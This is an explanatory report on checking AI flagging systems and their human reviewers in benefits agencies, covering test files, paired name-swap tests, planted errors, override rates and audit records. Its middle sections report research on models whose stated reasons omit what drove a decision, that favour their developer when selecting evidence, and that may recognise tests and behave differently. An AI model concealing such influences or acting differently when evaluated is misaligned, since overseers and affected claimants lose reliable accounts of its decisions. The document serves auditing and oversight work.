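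Independently established facts make better labels. They might come from the population register for a claimant suspected of living with a partner, or from payroll data for one suspected of emigrating. Successful appeals are also useful, but they cover only the people who appealed.

Outcomes also provide only partial information. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message routed to one department. The result shows whether the message belonged there, but not which other department should have received it.

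An agency could fill these gaps by having investigators settle a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the model's label. At two hours each, 500 cases would take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year for one person. That is a lot of work, but the agency could use some of the results for training and keep the rest for testing.

When the rules don't cover a case, such as the man who stays three nights a week, the training label should be "not covered" until whoever sets the rules decides the case.

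## How can anyone check that the flags are honest and that review works?

A reviewer can correct a wrong classification only if the system discloses it and she then notices the mistake. If a system discloses 80% of its wrong classifications and reviewers correct 80% of those, they correct 64% overall. An agency can't tell from that figure alone whether it needs better software or less hurried reviewers.

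*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the main US food-assistance programme, therefore varied the two rates separately. Reviewing the AI's flags brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target when the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, and also 17 when reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors instead of 80%. An agency would need a different test to detect each of these failures.

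### Testing the system on files with known answers

An agency needs test files in which the tester already knows what the model will have to classify to measure the share of classifications the model discloses. The flags alone aren't enough because they omit the classifications the model didn't disclose.

For the housing office, a tester could write 40 complaints, leave the flat number out of two, and ask the model only for an inspection schedule. The model passes if it mentions what it did with those two. For the benefits agency, the tester could combine a tenancy agreement from 2022 with a recent form on which the claimant says she lives alone. A truthful flag would give the agreement's date and mention the form.

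Some files should also lack a document that the decision depends on. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would therefore make a system look better than it is.

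Suppose the test files contain 80 consequential classifications and the model raises 90 flags.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| Disclosure rate | Consequential classifications that the model flagged | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Needless flags | Flags that disclosed nothing consequential | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Accuracy of reasons | Cases where a known fact changed the result and the flag named that fact | 10 of 40 (25%) |

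The tester has to report the first two together, since a model could disclose everything by flagging everything. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell from the 71 errors how many sound passages that system also criticised. The accuracy of the reasons is harder to measure because the tester first has to find out what changed the result.

### Changing one fact at a time

A tester can check whether a claimant's name affects her classification by copying her file, changing only the name, and giving the model both versions. A single pair is weak evidence, because the model may classify the same file differently each time.

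Suppose the tester runs 1,000 pairs, each with a local-sounding and a foreign-sounding name. The model treats both versions alike in 910 pairs, flags only the foreign-sounding name in 60, and only the local-sounding name in 30. If names made no difference, the 90 mismatches should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would happen by chance only about once in 500 tests, so the name very probably matters.

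The tester then reads the reasons in the 90 mismatched pairs. The name wouldn't appear in all of them even if the reasons were honest, because perhaps 60 of the mismatches are random. But if the name never appears, the reasons are omitting its influence.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this method and applied it to seven models that made decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one test with 2,500 loan applications, they varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one application, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one version, but as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other.

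A loan officer who read either explanation would have seen a sensible remark about debt, and she could have checked the figures and found them correct. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two versions, which a reviewer with one real applicant can't do.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method by secretly instructing a model to be biased. The method found 85% of these hidden biases. It can only find influences that a person or a model has proposed for testing, so an agency should add suggestions from caseworkers and claimants.

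### Do stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Researchers have studied this by adding hints to the questions they give models. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

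Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases where a hint had swayed them. On average, they acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. One way of grading the reasoning gave an overall rate of 69.7%, and another gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. An agency therefore shouldn't use a published rate to predict how honest a model will be about benefit claims.

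For review, it matters more where models acknowledged the hint. Young's rough keyword count found signs of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. A reviewer who sees only the finished flag could miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

Newer models often ignore such hints, so the old tests reveal less about them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found other influences that newer models don't disclose. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to pick the best of four answers to each question in a spreadsheet. One model had written all four, but the researchers had randomly labelled them as the work of different models. Both agents favoured answers labelled as the work of more capable models. The researchers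 checked 250 runs per agent on each of two sets of questions, and no report to the user mentioned the labels.

Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An agency that doesn't want nationality to affect a classification should therefore withhold it where possible, rather than rely on the model to ignore it or admit to using it. (Other facts in the file may still reveal it, so the paired test remains necessary.)

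Bias can also affect which evidence a model selects. Betley and colleagues asked models for research relevant to a choice between two jobs. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper that tends to support changing jobs in 50% of its answers when the new job was at Anthropic, its developer, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper exists, so checking the citation would not reveal the problem. Similarly, every quotation in a benefits flag could be accurate while the selection favours one conclusion.

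Classifiers that grade people's work can have the same fault. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that an author's stated age influenced models' judgments of a text, but that the models almost never mentioned age in their explanations.

There is also evidence that stated reasons are useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its behaviour in similar cases. This held for every model in the study, and for the best ones the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. A hint test may exaggerate how unfaithful a model's reasoning is, because the model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning.

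Asking for better explanations isn't a reliable solution. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show which changes to a text would reverse their own decision. Larger models did this more faithfully, but one type of prompt made the explanations look more like human reasoning and less faithful.

A reviewer should therefore treat a stated reason as a claim about the case, not as an account of what happened inside the model. A reason such as "The tenancy agreement is from 2022" is worth checking whether or not it influenced the score. If the stated evidence doesn't justify cutting the claimant's payments, the reviewer should reject the flag, however the model reached it.

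A good stated reason for a flag doesn't prove that the model selected cases fairly. Suppose two claimants have equally old tenancy agreements and the model flags only the one with a foreign-sounding name. Her reviewer may correctly conclude that her agreement needs checking, but only someone who compares many cases can discover that the other claimant was never asked about hers.

### When the model recognises the test

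A model that can tell a test from ordinary work may disclose more during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

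That study measured only whether models can recognise a test, and evidence on whether they act on that recognition is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research in which changing a model's awareness of being tested shifted its behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. It also cites research in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on open models' answers. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a reasoning record that doesn't mention testing doesn't prove the model was unaware of it.

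*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

An agency can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real files, with the usual typing errors and irrelevant attachments, and sending them through the normal software. It can then check them as the recognition study did, by mixing them with real files and asking the model to tell the two apart. If the model does much better than guessing, the test files are still too easy to recognise. A poor score is less conclusive, since the model might not answer honestly.

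The agency also needs to compare the test results with live work. Caseworkers can take a random sample of finished files, including unflagged ones, list the consequential classifications themselves, and check how many the model flagged. If the model flagged 75% in the test but only 50% in the live sample, the agency should base its plans on the 50%.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have tested human reviewers during live work for decades. Threat Image Projection (TIP) software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the inserted image. If not, staff search the bag. The main measure is the hit rate, the share of fake threats the officer detects.

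Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Software inserted a fake threat in 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

Officers with higher TIP hit rates were also more likely to find the real items, so the fake threats measured a relevant skill. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones. An officer who detects 90% of the fake threats may therefore miss more than 10% of the real ones.

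One reason may be that some of the fake images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), airport officers rated 600 TIP images and found artifacts or an implausible scene in 34% of them. Some showed a gun passing through another object, or lying where no attacker would hide it. These flaws affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Officers who learn to spot these flaws could get high scores without becoming better at finding weapons.

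Planted threats may also help reviewers find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. An agency that plants only expired tenancy agreements may therefore mostly train its reviewers to find expired tenancy agreements.

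### Planting wrong flags

Suppose a benefits agency plants 50 wrong flags among its reviewers' ordinary cases. In one, a fictional claimant seems to live with a man named on an old tenancy agreement, but a test entry in the population register shows that he has moved out. Other files involve missing documents, misread rules and people who share a name. The agency checks beforehand that a careful reviewer could find each error with her usual tools.

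The reviewers accept 12 of the 50, a miss rate of 24%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 14% to 37%. With 200 planted flags and 48 accepted, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to about 19% to 30%. These intervals assume the cases are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if one or two reviewers made most of the mistakes.

The 24% figure applies only to mistakes like the planted ones. If real errors are subtler, reviewers will miss more of them, as officers did in the covert airport tests. Basing the planted errors on real mistakes found through appeals would make the test more realistic.

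The agency should also record why a reviewer rejected a planted flag. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted errors in the material given to language models acting as judges. The models adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they may have remembered the real case rather than checked the record. They explicitly corrected the error in 9% of rulings, or 25% when the prompt told them this was their duty. Similarly, a benefits reviewer might reject a planted flag because she rejects most flags. If she writes that the man moved out in 2023, the agency knows she found the error.

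The agency also has to plant correct flags to catch reviewers who reject indiscriminately. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026) found that detailed accounts of how an AI had done its work made some AI reviewers confidently reject correct work, though the accounts didn't make reviewers miss errors. In a test containing only errors, this tendency to reject would have counted as success. People may react differently, but a test that includes correct flags would show whether they do.

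### Why the override rate says so little

Many organisations can easily report an override rate, the share of classifications that reviewers reject or change, but two offices with the same rate can be in very different situations. Here are two hypothetical offices that each review 1,000 flags.

| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong flags | 50 | 400 |
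| Wrong flags overturned | 50 | 20 |
| Right flags overturned | 0 | 30 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong flags accepted | 0 | 380 |

The reviewers in the second office do no better than they would by overturning one flag in 20 at random. Yet a manager could cite the 5% overturn rate from either office as evidence that the system is reliable. A high rate is ambiguous too, because reviewers may be correcting a bad system or rejecting good flags.

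Testing whether reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones requires knowing which outputs are wrong. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 experts to score teaching videos, then showed them an AI's scores, some of which were planted errors. The experts rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own. Their agreement ratings separated the planted errors from the correct scores with an AUROC of 0.77, clearly better than guessing (0.5) but far from perfect (1.0). Counting revisions would not have measured this, because an expert who disagreed with the AI could keep her own score.

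Planted cases make the override rate much more informative. Let *w* be the share of live flags that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of right flags they overturn. Then

override rate = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*, so *w* = (override rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Reviewers overturned 38 of the 50 planted wrong flags, so *c* is 76%. Suppose they also overturned 3 of 50 planted right flags, so *f* is 6%, and that their override rate on live cases is 20%. Then *w* is 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. Out of 1,000 live flags, 200 are wrong and reviewers accept about 48 of them.

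This estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. If reviewers catch only 41% of real errors rather than 76%, the same override rate implies that 400 of the 1,000 flags are wrong and that reviewers accept 236 of those. To check the estimate, the agency should have investigators independently determine whether each flag in a random sample of accepted flags was correct.

Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers who receive randomly assigned cases. If most overturn about 20% and one overturns 2%, the difference probably comes from how they review. That reviewer may be careless or may be the only one applying the rules correctly, so a manager should read some of her cases before drawing a conclusion.

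### Is it fair to plant errors?

Planting errors deceives staff and uses time that real claimants need. At 15 minutes each, the 100 planted files would take 25 hours. But this is easier to justify than letting an unknown number of people lose their payments because nobody checked whether the review worked.

Airport officers know that TIP monitors them, though not which bags contain a fake. Benefits reviewers should get the same notice. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors. Withholding this may be acceptable in a short experiment with volunteers, but staff who discovered a secret test of their daily work could reasonably feel betrayed.

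Planted errors must also not harm anyone. The agency should use fictional claimants, because a false fact in a real person's file might remain there after the test and reach another department. The payment system has to ignore any approval of a planted flag, and the screen should show that it was a test as soon as the reviewer decides. Nobody should plant a false target on a live strike list, where one technical failure could kill people. Armed forces can run the test on a copy of the list during an exercise.

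Scores for individual reviewers need care. If ten reviewers share the 50 planted wrong flags, each gets five. A reviewer who misses two has a miss rate of 40%, with an interval of about 12% to 77%, which is too wide to justify discipline. Buser and colleagues found that an officer had to see about 214 fake threats on average before the scores reached the reliability that experts recommend when results have consequences for individuals. The number could differ for benefits reviewers, but five is too few.

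The results can still show that a team needs more time, better training or fewer flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when managers measure how many cases staff process, overriding a system should not harm their careers. Otherwise a reviewer who spends 20 minutes finding a planted error could get a poor annual appraisal despite doing well on the test.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

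To repeat these checks, an auditor needs records that the system and the agency created at the time, not just a folder of approved decisions.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The files exactly as the model received them, with dates | Whether the model saw the whole document, and how old it was |
| Model version, instructions and threshold | Whether errors began after an update |
| Full output for flagged and unflagged cases, with any available reasoning | Classifications and influences that the flag left out |
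| The screen the reviewer saw | Whether it showed the evidence against the classification |
| Documents opened, time spent, decision and reason | Whether the reviewer had a basis for agreeing |
| A separate list of planted cases | Miss rates, and whether test cases have leaked into live statistics or training data |
| Appeals and later corrections | Errors that everyone missed at first |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason from reviewers who agree, though agencies rarely need one. It also recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. A specific reason takes little time to write, and if 300 approvals contain the same sentence, the auditor can start with those. Records of how long a file was open are weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been away.

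Missing records can make a question impossible to answer. The airport's TIP system kept only total counts of the ordinary bags that officers rejected. Many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate the officers' false alarm rate.

Yorke lost the original outputs of an experiment when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them. Yorke had also used a general model name instead of a fixed version. Repeat runs five months later gave different labels from the earlier set-ups, and Yorke could not separate the effect of the set-up from changes in the model.

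The auditor should choose the sample herself and see any cases the agency excluded. Yorke found that keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. An agency could report the higher figure truthfully and still mislead everyone who didn't know that questions had been removed.

These logs contain sensitive information about claimants and staff, so the agency has to restrict access and set a deletion date, which should fall after both the appeals deadline and the next audit. The agency's contract should also guarantee access to the exact model version until then. An auditor can then use the saved files and the same model to rerun a case with the claimant's name changed and see whether the classification changes.
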